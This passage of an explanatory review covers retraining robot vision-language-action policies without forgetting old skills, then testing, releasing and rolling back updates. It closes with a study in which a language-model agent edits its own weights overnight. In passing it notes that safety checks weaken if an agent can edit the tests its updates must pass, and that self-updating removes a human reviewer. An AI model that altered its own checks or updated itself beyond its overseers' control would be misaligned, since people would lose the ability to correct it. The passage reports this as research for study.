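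| SLCA | slower training of the backbone | 80.3 | −1.2 | 55.5 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | a penalty on changing important weights | 78.4 | 0.5 | 54.8 |
| RETAIN | averaging new and old weights | 76.3 | 1.8 | 54.4 |
| All tasks together | | 90.7 | | 54.7 |

Plain sequential training did at least as well as every method meant to prevent forgetting. The forgetting scores differed by little more than the measurement error, but several of these methods clearly made new tasks harder to learn. The robot arm also improved slightly at tasks it was never trained on.

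π0 improved from 18.9% to 29.5% on RoboCasa, and OpenVLA from 51.6% to 70.9% on ManiSkill, both without measurable forgetting. Forgetting also stayed below two points when the camera, lighting or robot position changed between tasks, and when the tasks came in a different order. A run of 30 tasks gave a similar result.

### Why so little was lost

The result depends on a combination of three things. Hu, Shim and colleagues removed them one at a time on the Spatial tasks:

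| Version | Final success | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, LoRA, large VLA | 81.2 | 0.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning instead | 29.9 | 78.7 |
| All weights trained, without LoRA | 7.3 | 40.9 |
| A network with 12 million parameters | 13.1 | 11.4 |

The small network's forgetting looks mild only because it had learned so little.

Reinforcement learning helps because the policy learns from its own attempts. Supervised training makes the demonstrator's actions more likely even if the policy would almost never have chosen them, which can require large changes. Reinforcement learning can only favour actions that the policy already tries, so its behaviour changes gradually. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measure this change on the new task as

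KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ_a π₀(a) · log(π₀(a) / π(a))

where π₀ is the policy before training and π the policy afterwards. The value is zero if the action probabilities haven't changed. In a small image-classification experiment, it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. They also trained OpenVLA to pick up a can in simulation. Reinforcement learning largely preserved its ability to open and close drawers, while supervised training reduced it.

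Supervised training can cause about as little forgetting as reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues found this when they used training examples produced by a model that had already learned through reinforcement learning. The result fits Xiao and colleagues' suspicion that recordings close to a VLA's own behaviour cause less forgetting than human demonstrations.

A large network keeps its earlier skills better because many of its weights barely affect them. Hu, Shim and colleagues estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much each new task's updates overlapped with the weights that mattered to earlier training. The overlap was 0.02 for OpenVLA-OFT and 0.16 for the small network.

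The reason LoRA limits forgetting is less certain. Even at rank 512, where its updates were about as complex as those of full training, forgetting was only 0.6 points. Hu, Shim and colleagues think LoRA helps by preventing a few layers from changing far more than the rest. But they kept the same learning rate when they trained all the weights, and final success fell far below its starting level. Some of that drop may have come from unstable training, which a lower rate might have avoided.

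The kitchen operator can't easily use this method. The LIBERO experiments used 5,120 to 10,240 attempts per task, and 10,240 attempts would take the kitchen arm more than eleven months. GRPO also needs a probability for each action, which the arm's action head doesn't provide.

### Two studies on real robots

Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, used supervised training on a pair of real arms. They recorded 500 demonstrations for each of five one-arm tasks, such as hanging up a cup, and 300 for each of five two-arm tasks, such as folding a T-shirt. They then trained all of π0.5's weights on one task after another. Scores out of 100, with partial credit for completed steps:

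| Training | One-arm tasks | Two-arm tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each task | 86.9 | 88.0 |
| One task after another | 31.4 | 38.3 |
| One after another, with replay | 97.2 | 97.2 |
| All tasks together | 82.6 | 83.2 |

Without replay, performance on earlier tasks fell by an average of 81 points in the one-arm sequence and 69 in the two-arm sequence. With replay, it rose by one or two points.

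Replay also beat joint training on all the tasks for the same number of steps. In the one-arm sequence, nearly all of that advantage came from the button-pressing task, where joint training scored only 33. The advantage was spread more evenly across the two-arm tasks. Each method was trained only once, so these results don't show that learning in sequence is generally better.

The amount of stored data mattered less than how often training used it. A store equal to 2% of one task's demonstrations, shared among all the old tasks, was enough to prevent forgetting on average. By the fifth one-arm task, that meant two recordings per task. But when only one training batch in twenty came from the store, earlier tasks lost 21 points. One batch in five worked best overall. Drawing half the batches from the store protected old skills better but made new ones harder to learn.

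Zhu and colleagues also found that the action scale has to stay fixed. A VLA outputs numbers in a standard range, which software converts into real movements using statistics from the training data. If each task has its own conversion, the same output produces a different movement after every update. Keeping the first task's conversion throughout gave the best results.

Liu, Li and colleagues, in *Towards Long-Lived Robots*, compared supervised training with a method called LifeLong-RFT. Both versions trained all the weights of NORA-Long, a VLA that outputs actions as tokens, and both replayed five demonstrations per old task. For each recorded moment, LifeLong-RFT generates eight possible movements and rewards each one according to

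r = 0.7·M + 0.3·P + 0.1·V

where M is the share of tokens that match the demonstration, P is how closely the decoded movement follows it, and V is 1 if the output is valid. The robot doesn't have to make any attempts during training.

On LIBERO, forgetting fell from 25.2 to 3.1 points on the Goal tasks, but only from 17.3 to 12.8 on the long ones. On a real Franka arm that learned four tasks from 20 demonstrations each, it fell from 18.3 to 6.1, even though average success just after learning each task rose from 56.3% to 80.0%.

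LifeLong-RFT trained every weight without the collapse that Hu, Shim and colleagues saw, which suggests that LoRA isn't always necessary. However, it used replay and a learning rate twenty times lower. Because it rewards the model for acting like a demonstrator, it also doesn't show how much a real robot would forget while learning from its own successes and failures.

### Whether the results conflict

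The studies agree much more closely once they are sorted by training method and use of old data:

| Study | Setting | Training | Old data | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu, Shim and colleagues | simulated | reinforcement learning with LoRA | none | −2 to 2 |
| Hu, Shim and colleagues | simulated | supervised | none | 79 |
| Liu, Kim and colleagues | simulated | supervised | none | 56 to 76 |
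| Liu, Kim and colleagues | simulated | supervised | replay | −7 to 8 |
| Zhu and colleagues | real | supervised | none | 69 to 81 |
| Zhu and colleagues | real | supervised | replay | −2 |
| Liu, Li and colleagues | real | supervised | replay | 18 |
| Liu, Li and colleagues | real | LifeLong-RFT | replay | 6 |

Supervised training without old data erased most earlier skills both in simulation and on real robots. Hu, Shim and colleagues' main result therefore differs from Zhu and colleagues' result mainly because the training methods differed. Zhu and colleagues say real data cause more forgetting than earlier simulated tests found, but the low forgetting figures in those tests came from reinforcement learning or replay.

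Simulation could still make forgetting look milder than it is. Zhu and colleagues point out that benchmark tasks resemble each other and may appear in a model's original training data. Earlier studies also set the action scale using all the tasks, including ones the robot hadn't learned yet. None of the studies in this group tested reinforcement learning from a real robot's own attempts without old data, so its resistance to forgetting in that setting is unproven.

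Reinforcement learning doesn't always prevent forgetting either. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on newer and more varied reasoning tasks, and standard reinforcement learning caused substantial forgetting. They argue that a small change in behaviour on the new task protects performance on old tasks only if the tasks are similar. Their models didn't control robots, but a kitchen arm that learns to handle mugs and then a dishwasher could face the same problem.

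Replay may not preserve a skill's robustness to changed conditions. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) trained π0 on LIBERO tasks in sequence with replay, and it forgot almost nothing under ordinary conditions. When they tested the old tasks with changes from LIBERO-Plus, such as a moved camera or different lighting, forgetting ranged from 16 points on the long tasks to 48 on the Object tasks. Success under these changes often fell to almost zero after training on one or two more tasks.

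The stored demonstrations all came from ordinary scenes, so replay may have narrowed the skills to those scenes. Ruiz and colleagues tested one model in a single run, but guarding against this problem takes little effort. The kitchen operator should store recordings made under both the old and new lamps and test old skills under both.

### What each remedy costs

**Replaying old data** has the best evidence for supervised training. *RECALL* (2026) also found that training a VLA only on new recordings of recoveries caused severe forgetting, while mixing in old data prevented it. The old data needs little storage, as Zhu and colleagues' 4,000 demonstrations take up only 35 gigabytes. Using old data in a fifth of the batches increases the number of training steps by 25%. But keeping video of an office may raise privacy concerns.

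The kitchen operator can replay successful attempts from the arm's own log instead of the developer's original data. These attempts should cover every task staff still use the arm for, because replaying attempts with mugs won't preserve its ability to wipe.

**Retraining from the original checkpoint** on everything collected, as RECAP and ROBO-COP do, avoids gradual drift. It also lets the operator remove a bad batch of recordings and train again without it. But the amount of training grows quickly as tasks are added. If each task needs 4,000 steps, adding ten tasks one at a time with replay takes 49,000 steps in total, while retraining on all the tasks after each addition takes 220,000. For a single arm with a few dozen recordings, that may still be only a few nights of computing.

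**Separate adapters** keep each task's changes in its own LoRA matrices, so learning one task can't alter another. In Hu, Shim and colleagues' experiments, each adapter had about 100 million parameters, or roughly 200 megabytes at two bytes per parameter. The drawback is that training on one task can't improve performance on another. The system also has to choose the right adapter, which the orchestrator could do for clear requests but perhaps not for vague ones like "tidy up". Using one adapter per site avoids that choice, but each adapter still has to hold all the skills used at its site.

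**Penalties on weight change** need no stored recordings during later training. Elastic weight consolidation adds a term to the loss:

L = L_new + (λ/2) · Σ_k F_k · (θ_k − θ_k,old)²

F_k estimates how strongly weight k affects the old tasks, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The evidence that the penalty helps VLAs is weak. In Liu, Kim and colleagues' supervised tests on the Object tasks, π0's forgetting was 61 points with the penalty and 70 without it, and another model showed no improvement. Luo, Wang and colleagues report less forgetting with a newer penalty, which protects the weights that changed most during earlier tasks, but they tested it only on vision-language models.

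For the kitchen arm, the simplest choice is to train at the diagnosed ranks, take one batch in five from old recordings, and leave the action scale unchanged. The operator should keep the old recordings even if the update seems to have preserved every skill. When Liu, Kim and colleagues retrained π0 on a task it had apparently lost, it recovered the skill in 6 to 11% of the original training steps. A lost skill may therefore need only brief retraining, provided the operator still has the recordings for it.

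### When old movements are wrong

Preserving all earlier behaviour is a mistake if the robot or its surroundings have changed permanently. Suppose a worn joint makes the kitchen arm stop one centimetre too low. The old recordings then contain commands that no longer put the gripper in the right place. Replaying them during training reinforces those outdated commands, and a penalty on weight change makes them harder to correct.

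The effect also depends on the policy's training objective. Suppose four-fifths of the training examples contain the corrected command, one-fifth contain the old one, and nothing in the images distinguishes them. A policy trained on squared error would learn the average and make only 0.8 centimetres of the one-centimetre correction. OpenVLA-OFT trains on absolute error, which favours the median, so it would learn the full correction. π0's action expert learns a distribution of possible movements, so it might still produce the old one about a fifth of the time.

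If a joint in a robot arm wears, repair or recalibration should come first. If the wear is permanent, the operator can adjust the commands in the old recordings or leave out recordings that depend on that joint. Recordings that teach the arm which object to pick up are still useful if their movements can be corrected. Reinforcement learning forgets little because it trains on the policy's own attempts, but this could also make it learn slowly here if the policy rarely tries the movement it now needs.

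The forgetting score also needs a new baseline. If wiping succeeded 85% of the time before the joint wore down and 65% afterwards, the operator should compare the updated agent's success rate with 65%. Otherwise, the score will count the drop caused by the worn joint as forgetting caused by training.

### One model for a fleet or one for each robot

A shared policy lets every robot benefit from the others' experience, as the 16 robots in Learning while Deploying did. It can also work on robots that contributed no experience, as the final tests of Collective Experience Learning showed. But those robots were the same model as the rest of the fleet, and they probably differed less than machines with years of uneven wear would.

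Training on one kind of robot can also weaken skills learned on another. When Zhu and colleagues alternated one-arm and two-arm tasks in a single policy, the one-arm training badly damaged the two-arm skills, even with replay. After they raised the share of old batches from 20% to 30% and sampled two-arm recordings twice as often as one-arm ones, average forgetting over all ten tasks fell to 2.7 points. A fleet owner might have to give extra weight to recordings from unusual robots, because a uniform sample would include few of them.

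Separate versions avoid this interference and limit the damage from a bad update to one machine. But each robot then learns from less data, and every version needs its own test. With ROBO-COP's window of 25 trials, a hundred versions would need 2,500 trials per round of updates. An average over the fleet could also hide the loss of a skill on one robot, which is especially dangerous if that skill keeps people safe.

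A compromise is to share one policy and add a small adapter only where a robot or site differs. A hundred 200-megabyte adapters would take up only 20 gigabytes, so testing them would cost far more than storing them. None of these experiments compared this arrangement with a fully shared policy, so it is a reasonable but unproven starting point. If the company installs a second arm on another floor, both arms could start with the same policy. The operator would add an adapter only if one arm kept failing at a task the other could do and recalibrating it didn't help.

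## Testing, releasing and withdrawing an update

The kitchen operator now has two candidates, one trained at the diagnosed ranks and one with changes only in the action head. Either might grasp mugs better than the incumbent, and either might have become worse at something nobody has thought to check. Software engineers usually handle this by exposing a new version to real conditions gradually, starting where a mistake costs least. For robots, the order could be:

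| Stage | Can catch | Can't catch |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on recordings | wrong formats, a changed action scale, large prediction errors | whether a movement succeeds |
| Simulation or a learned world model | large drops in success, some dangerous behaviour | small differences, and anything the model gets wrong |
| Shadow deployment | strange or slow responses to real requests | the consequences of those responses |
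| Supervised trials on one robot | moderate changes in real success | rare failures, problems at other sites |
| A few robots | differences between sites and machines | most rare failures |
| The whole fleet, with monitoring | rare failures and slow decline | a failure before it happens |

Rollback comes last. It doesn't find problems but limits how long a bad update stays in service.

### Tests that don't move the robot

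Offline tests confirm that the updated model accepts the same images and instructions as the current one and returns actions in the same format and scale. Engineers can also compare its predicted movements with demonstrations kept out of training. A large error is a good reason to stop, but a small one doesn't show that the arm will succeed. Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* that one model can produce different outcomes in the same physical set-up, and that different outputs can lead to the same outcome.

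A simulator reacts to the robot, but someone has to build it. Several groups instead use a world model, here a video model that predicts what the robot's cameras will see after a given movement. The policy receives the predicted images and chooses its next movement, and this repeats until the video is finished. A person or a vision-language model then scores the video.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team checked such predictions against more than 1,600 real trials of eight policy versions. The world model ranked the versions well on ordinary tasks, although it understated their success rates. It also correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would lower one policy's performance more than a new background or extra toys on the table. With unfamiliar objects, all the versions did badly and were hard to tell apart.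 The team also edited hazards into the scenes, found potentially unsafe behaviour, and reproduced examples of it on a real robot. This may be the best use of a world model, since testers can find unsafe behaviour without risking injury from a real robot.

*RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 with a real-world ranking of eight policies, using 100 GPU-hours. This is weaker evidence for judging an update, because the eight policies may differ widely in performance, while a candidate and its incumbent may differ by only five points. In *DreamTrue* (2026), predicted success rates were off by an average of 12.9 points with an ordinary world model and 7.1 with an improved one. The ordinary model tended to turn failed grasps into successes, which is a problem when the update is meant to fix failed grasps.

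Other results also suggest caution:

- *PrimeSim* (2026) describes a world model that scored 70.2 for following local arm movements but 37.1 for interactions such as pushing, pulling and dropping. That 37.1 was still the best of six models.
- In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some models reversed the real order of two policies when they generated video in only two steps.
- *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a world model tuned on familiar versions may misrank a policy that visits new states or exploits modelling errors.

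A world model can therefore help reject poor candidates, but it shouldn't approve one on its own.

### Shadow deployment

In shadow deployment, the candidate model receives the live images and requests while the current model moves the arm. The system records where the candidate would have acted differently. In the kitchen, this could show that the candidate responds too slowly or reaches for a glass when someone asks for a mug.

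A test in which the candidate only proposes movements while the incumbent controls the arm can't show whether the candidate's grasp would have worked. If the candidate proposes lifting a mug, the proposal doesn't move the mug, and the next image shows the result of the incumbent's movement. Once the two versions choose different movements, the candidate is responding to situations it wouldn't have created. Unlike a website, which can send visitors to the old and new versions at the same time, an arm can follow only one version at a time. A parallel simulator can carry out the candidate's movements, but the simulator's errors then affect the test.

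### A complete procedure, tested in simulation

In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) built a release procedure for the kind of versioned capability modules they had proposed earlier. They tested it on a simulated arm with modules for grasping, aligning and placing objects. Each module had 14 candidate versions, six improved and eight deliberately faulty.

The procedure registers a candidate and compares it with the version in service:

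- **Interface:** can the existing planner still call the module correctly?
- **Safety rules:** do the current rules and permissions cover everything it can do?
- **Behaviour:** how have its success, speed, retries, rule violations, anomalies and recoveries changed?
- **Recovery:** can the system still stop safely, use a fallback and return to the old version?

For example, a new grasping module might succeed more often by gripping 40% harder and skipping an alignment check. Each grasp stays below the force limit, so a rule that checks single actions would not block any of them. But anomalies rise from 5% to 18%, and the rollback procedure relied on the alignment check. Comparing whole versions can detect both changes.

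A candidate then goes through a sandbox, an isolated test with added noise and delays, and through shadow deployment. If it passes, it enters service under monitoring, and the system can roll it back. Qin and colleagues ran six rounds of updates 15 times. Results in the last round, in percent:

| Measure | No updates | Unchecked updates | Full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 65.5 | 72.9 | 67.4 |
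| Unsafe activation | 0 | 60.0 | 0 |
| Rule violations | 10.2 | 28.2 | 9.4 |

Unsafe activation is the share of activated candidates that led to unsafe execution. Rule violations are the share of attempts that broke or nearly broke a safety rule.

The 60% figure probably means that the last update was unsafe in nine of 15 runs, because its standard deviation of 49 points fits a measure that was either 0 or 100% in each run. Faulty versions made up 57% of the candidates, and the unchecked system activated every version it received. The figure therefore reflects the experimenters' choice of candidates and is weak evidence of how often ordinary training produces a dangerous update.

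The benefit of updating is also uncertain. Unchecked updates raised success by 7.4 points over no updates, while the full procedure raised it by only 1.9. The 5.5-point gap could be chance (p = 0.094), and Qin and colleagues estimate that detecting it reliably would take 25 to 30 runs. The experiment is good evidence that the procedure stops planted faults, but much weaker evidence that it lets improvements through.

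A separate test at three levels of strictness raises the same doubt. The paper reports that the procedure blocked every faulty candidate, but it also reports "false accept" rates of 54% for simulation, 59% for a real-robot setting and 64% for a workplace shared with people. These results contradict each other if a false accept is a faulty version that entered service. The paper explains that stricter settings reject more candidates, which suggests that the rates count good updates that were rejected.

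### What the individual stages caught

The initial comparison blocked 18 of the 24 faulty candidates, and later stages caught the other six. One type of faulty candidate passed the initial comparison because it raised the anomaly rate by 0.04, just under the threshold of 0.05. Five such updates in a row could each pass and together raise the rate by 0.20. To prevent this, an operator can compare each candidate with the original release as well as with the current version.

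Of the regressions found in the sandbox or shadow deployment, 40% appeared only in shadow deployment, including every case of unstable retrying. The total excludes regressions missed in both stages, so the 40% isn't the share of all regressions that shadow deployment can find.

To test rollback, Qin and colleagues added sensor noise, delayed the motors or shifted the objects after an update had entered service. The system returned to a safe working state in 79.6% of triggered rollbacks (the paper's abstract gives 79.8%). About one in five failed, even though the tests ran in a simulator, which can restore an earlier state instantly. A real arm can't be reset that way, and might be holding a cup of hot coffee when the rollback starts. The success rate also leaves out harm done before the trigger and failures that never trigger a rollback.

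They also estimated what would happen without individual stages:

| Removed | Unsafe activation | Successful rollbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 79.6% |
| Sandbox | 12.5% | 66.7% |
| Shadow deployment | 6.2% | 74.1% |
| Recovery check | 4.0% | 58.3% |
| Monitoring | 10.4% | 52.1% |

These estimates come mostly from recalculating the original logs, so they don't account for how removing one stage would have changed later events. The planted faults also closely matched the checks. Nobody has tested the procedure on a real robot or a fleet, or against the unplanned side effects of fine-tuning a VLA.

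### How many trials a comparison needs

Once a candidate reaches the real arm, the operator has to decide how many trials to run. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared over D-Squared*, gives a rule that is easy to remember:

n ≈ 16·p(1−p) / δ²

Here n is the number of trials per version, p is the average of the two success rates, and δ is the difference to detect. The rule gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if the versions are equally good.

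The 16 comes from the noise in the measurement. One attempt has a variance of p(1−p), so the difference between two measured success rates has a standard error of

SE = √(2·p(1−p) / n)

A difference of about two standard errors counts as significant. To exceed that threshold in 80% of experiments, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors above it. Setting δ = 2.84·SE and solving for n gives a factor of 2 × 2.84², or about 16.

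Near 50% success, where the noise is greatest, the rule gives:

| Difference | Trials per version | Time for both versions at 30 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 100 | 7 days |
| 10 points | 400 | 27 days |
| 5 points | 1,600 | 107 days |
| 2 points | 10,000 | 22 months |

The table in MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test* gives 389 trials per version to tell a 50% rate from a 60% rate, which is close to the shortcut's estimate. Halving the difference quadruples the number of trials needed. With 25 trials per version, the length of ROBO-COP's test window, an operator could reliably detect only differences of about 40 percentage points or more.

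The kitchen arm succeeds 72% of the time. The operator would need about 283 trials of each version, or 19 days of requests, to detect an improvement to 82%. Many of the 5-point differences in robotics papers would fail to meet this standard, and a small office can't meet it for every update.

### Using the same starting conditions

Some of the noise comes from random differences in starting positions. One version may get mugs in the middle of the counter while the other gets them against the wall. If both versions attempt every position, this difference largely cancels out.

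In a paired test, only the positions where the versions disagree provide evidence about which is better. If d is the share of such positions, the number of pairs needed for 80% power is approximately

n ≈ 8·(d − δ²) / δ²

Suppose success rates are near 50% and differ by 10 points, with the candidate alone succeeding at 15% of positions and the incumbent alone at 5%. The versions then disagree at 20% of positions, so d = 0.20 and n = 8 × 0.19 / 0.01 = 152 trials per version instead of 400. If they disagreed at half the positions, as they would if their results were unrelated, the formula would give 392, and pairing would save only 8 trials per version. Pairing should help most with small updates, because the two versions will usually succeed and fail in the same places. *DC-Ada* (2026), which adapts teams of robots, uses shared conditions to reduce both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected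 updates.

McNemar's test turns the disagreements into a p-value, the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the versions are equally good. Suppose the incumbent alone succeeds b times and the candidate alone c times. For fewer than 25 disagreements, *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) gives the exact formula as

p = 2 · Σ C(b+c, i) / 2^(b+c), for i from 0 to the smaller of b and c

where C(b+c, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from b+c. If the candidate wins nine disagreements and loses two, p = 0.065, which misses the usual limit of 0.05. Ten wins and two losses give 0.039. ESI's lead of 55 matched cases to 18, by contrast, would arise by chance far less than once in a thousand experiments.

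Gläßer and colleagues work out what sharing some of the scenes achieves. Suppose each version attempts a task J times in each of K scenes, and both versions face a share q of the same scenes. The variance of the measured difference is then

2·[(1 − q)·σ² + B/J] / K

where σ² measures how much the scenes differ in difficulty and B the luck within a scene. Repeating attempts reduces only the second term, so forty mug positions tried once usually tell the operator more than ten positions tried four times.

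Two robots were tested on randomly arranged IKEA shelves. When half the tests used the same scenes for both robots, the smallest detectable gap between their success rates shrank. For doors it was 25.6 percentage points instead of 33.3, and for drawers 18.3 instead of 23.2. These figures allow a 10% chance of a false alarm instead of 5%. Small samples could also reverse the result. The first robot opened 88% of drawers overall and the second 64%, but on two of the random subsets the first scored 65% and the second 71%.

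If every test uses the same scenes, developers can tune the robot to them. The kitchen operator could keep half the mug positions from one update to the next and replace the rest. Each test would still use the same positions for every version.

### Running the trials fairly

An operator who knows which version is running may place an object more carefully or judge a near miss more kindly. In *Mulligan* (2026), the operator runs every version from each starting position under anonymous labels, which the system reshuffles for the next position. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) also randomizes the order of the versions, so that changes in light, wear and the operator's attention affect them about equally. If the current version were tested on Monday and the updated one on Friday, any difference in results could be due to other changes during the week.

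Stopping the trials as soon as the candidate looks better is also a mistake, because each extra look at the results makes it more likely that the candidate will appear better by chance. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents a test that allows for repeated looks and needs up to 32% fewer trials than earlier alternatives. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends this approach to scores with partial credit, which contain more information than success or failure alone.

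A test result applies only to the exact weights tested. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) notes that its confidence intervals ignore the variation between training runs. This hardly matters when deciding whether to release the tested weights, but if the operator repeats the training, even on the same recordings, the resulting weights are a new candidate and need a new test.

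To test the two kitchen candidates, the operator could mark 60 mug positions and run both candidates and the incumbent from each. Gläßer and colleagues report that one person ran about 150 trials in three days, so these 180 would take about four. If a candidate and the incumbent get different results at a quarter of the positions, 60 pairs of trials can detect an improvement in success rate of about 17 percentage points. That would be enough if the new training has fixed most of the missed grasps. The test should also include other tasks, such as handling spoons and wiping.

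### From a few robots to the fleet

If the company later has a hundred arms, sending the update to three of them first limits the damage, especially if the three include an old arm and one in an unusually dark room, which may reveal faults that the others wouldn't. Comparable arms should keep the current version, so that a change in performance caused by a new set of mugs isn't mistaken for an effect of the update.

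A small group won't reliably reveal rare failures. If the candidate does something dangerous once in a thousand requests, three arms handling thirty requests a day each have only a 47% chance of doing it within a week. A hundred arms would produce about three such failures a day, so the last stage of a release is also a test.

Monitoring has similar limits. When the operator compares new results with a well-established success rate, the 16 in Lehr's rule becomes 8. Detecting a fall from 72% to 62% then takes about 177 requests, or six days for one arm. A single dangerous movement should be enough to stop the arm. Nguyen and colleagues propose recording how long a robot takes to recover from a change, how much success it loses in the meantime, how much it forgets, and how often it breaks protected limits.

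Before the release, the operator should decide what will trigger a rollback and practise the rollback once. The arm needs to put down whatever it is holding before the rollback starts. The notes, blocking rules and alarm settings also have to return to the versions that match the old weights. Even a perfect rollback may not restore the old success rate, because the old weights will still miss mugs under the new lamps.

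### Five checks on what a robot may change

Nguyen and colleagues combine several lines of safety research into five checks for humanoids that update themselves:

| Check | What it requires | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Limited step size | no update larger than the tests can assess | training methods that keep a policy within safe limits |
| Simulated verification | a test in a simulator or world model before the robot changes | usable, but only as accurate as the model |
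| No loss of safety-critical skills | protected skills never get worse | no humanoid system known to enforce it |
| Agreement with the operator's intent | the robot's goals still match what people want | learning from human feedback, with little protection when a robot writes its own rewards |
| Human authority | people can pause learning, revert it and lock critical parts | guardrails for software agents' actions, but not yet for updates to humanoids |

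How large a correction the system should allow depends on how much relevant experience the robot has. After a technician replaces a gripper, for instance, the world model still describes the old one, so the system should allow only small corrections to the grasp until it has collected enough experience with the new gripper.

The clearest gap is in protecting safety-critical skills. An update can raise average success while removing a behaviour the robot rarely uses, such as stopping when a hand enters its path. The ten-point drop that ROBO-COP allows would be far too large for such a skill. Testing the skill also takes many trials, and even 300 without a failure can't rule out a true failure rate of up to 1%. A fixed safety stop outside the learned policy avoids much of this problem, because training can't weaken it.

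Nguyen and colleagues identify another gap in the robot's description of its own body. If the robot's calibration has drifted, an unsafe movement may pass a simulator test that relies on it, and most existing safeguards don't check for this. The checks are also much less useful if the agent can edit the tests its own updates must pass.

### Rules on products that change after sale

Safety standards for robots generally assume that a machine will keep behaving as it did when it was certified. Nguyen and colleagues found no clear way in these standards to recertify a robot that keeps changing. They also found no settled answer on who is responsible when behaviour the robot developed itself causes harm.

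The European Union's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and covers both physical and digital modifications made after sale. A modification is "substantial" if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it, and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk so that the machine needs new protective measures. A company that makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's obligations for the affected machine. The manufacturer's original risk assessment must also cover hazards from foreseeable self-evolving behaviour.

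The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk AI system. For systems that continue to learn, changes don't count as substantial if the provider specified them in advance and included them in the original assessment. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies its high-risk rules to AI in products such as machinery from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028, so the current text may give a different date.

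Before releasing a retrained version, the kitchen operator should ask the arm's manufacturer which updates its assessment covers. Lighter retraining that the assessment covers may need only a record of the change and its tests. An update that lets the arm handle knives could make the operator responsible for a new assessment.

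## What can go wrong when an agent changes itself

In the kitchen, the operator chose the training data, started the run and decided whether to release the result. Some researchers want the agent to do all of this alone. That would suit a robot that works far from any engineer, but it would remove the person who might notice that an update has made the robot less careful.

### An agent that edits its own weights

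*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) lets Qwen3.5-27B, a language model with 27 billion parameters, rewrite part of its own network between tasks. The model works in ALFWorld, a text-only simulated household. At each step it reads a description of the room, writes out some reasoning, and ends its reply with a command such as "open fridge 1". It has at most 50 steps per task and 512 tokens per reply. If the reasoning runs past the token limit, the reply contains no command and the step is wasted.

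Fan and colleagues call each pause between stretches of work a night. During a night:

1. The agent attempts 128 practice tasks and receives the full record, along with counts of completed tasks, steps without a command and replies that reached the token limit.
2. It writes programs to search the record for the cause of its failures.
3. It compares its internal features during concise replies with those during overlong ones, and takes the difference as a direction u.
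4. It edits its weights and runs the edited and unedited versions on the same practice tasks, in up to 20 rounds of tests and measurements.
5. If an edit looks good, it can ask once for a confirmation, in which both versions attempt 256 reserved tasks that it couldn't use earlier. It then keeps or withdraws the edit.

On the night that produced a lasting change, 1,366 of 4,418 practice steps had no command, and the agent worked out that every one of those replies had stopped at exactly 512 tokens. Its first edits, in late layers, had no clear effect. An edit to an earlier layer made the replies slightly longer, so the agent reversed the sign and increased the strength. The final edit changed one of the network's 1,184 weight tensors:

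W_new = W + 10·u·uᵀ·W

This multiplies the layer's output along u by eleven and leaves the rest unchanged, so a component of 0.2 along u becomes 2.2. The agent needed no gradients or second model, and the overnight run took 7.7 hours on one graphics card.

Fan and colleagues then ran the edited and original agents 48 times on each held-out task. Completion rose from 41.6% to 45.2%, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 5.2 points for the gain. The share of wasted steps fell from 45.9% to 39.5%, and episodes used about 8% fewer tokens. The edited agent did better on 60% of the tasks but worse on 29%.

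The agent kept one edit in four nights. It found nothing worth confirming on the first and third nights, and its promising edit on the fourth showed no gain on the reserved tasks. The results show one lasting improvement and no second one building on it, although the paper describes this as continual self-improvement. People also contributed more than that description suggests. After the first night failed, Fan and colleagues changed the testing tools so that short comparisons had to cover at least 64 tasks, and the agent made the successful edit the next night.

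Three smaller models from the same family did worse:

- The 2-billion-parameter model completed only 7.8% of its practice tasks, too few to measure an improvement, so it never started a night.
- The 4-billion-parameter model ran 15 comparisons. Its edits did clearly worse in 14 of them, and it withdrew.
- The 9-billion-parameter model changed two tensors without ever asking for a test. When its time ran out, the system ran the confirmation anyway, found no clear effect, and the model withdrew the edit.

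Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability appears as models get larger. The behaviour of the 9-billion-parameter model supports this, but the two middle models had only one night each. Even the largest model failed on three nights out of four, so one failed night is weak evidence that a smaller model lacks the ability.

### Would a longer limit have worked as well?

The agent repaired a narrow fault that the software around it made worse. When the agent's reply contains no command, the software sends the last 30 characters of the reply to the simulated household as if they were a command. The simulation returns a message that nothing happens, and the fragment then appears in the agent's next two prompts. The next step was wasted 27% of the time after a normal step and 80% of the time after six or more wasted steps in a row.

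An engineer who saw this record would probably first try a longer token limit, a prompt that asks for shorter reasoning, or a history without the fragments. Fan and colleagues kept the limit and prompt of an existing public test and don't report comparing the edit with any of these remedies. The edited agent still wasted nearly two-fifths of its steps, so a simpler remedy could well have done better. However, the edit saves tokens and adds nothing to the prompt, while a longer limit might encourage even longer replies.

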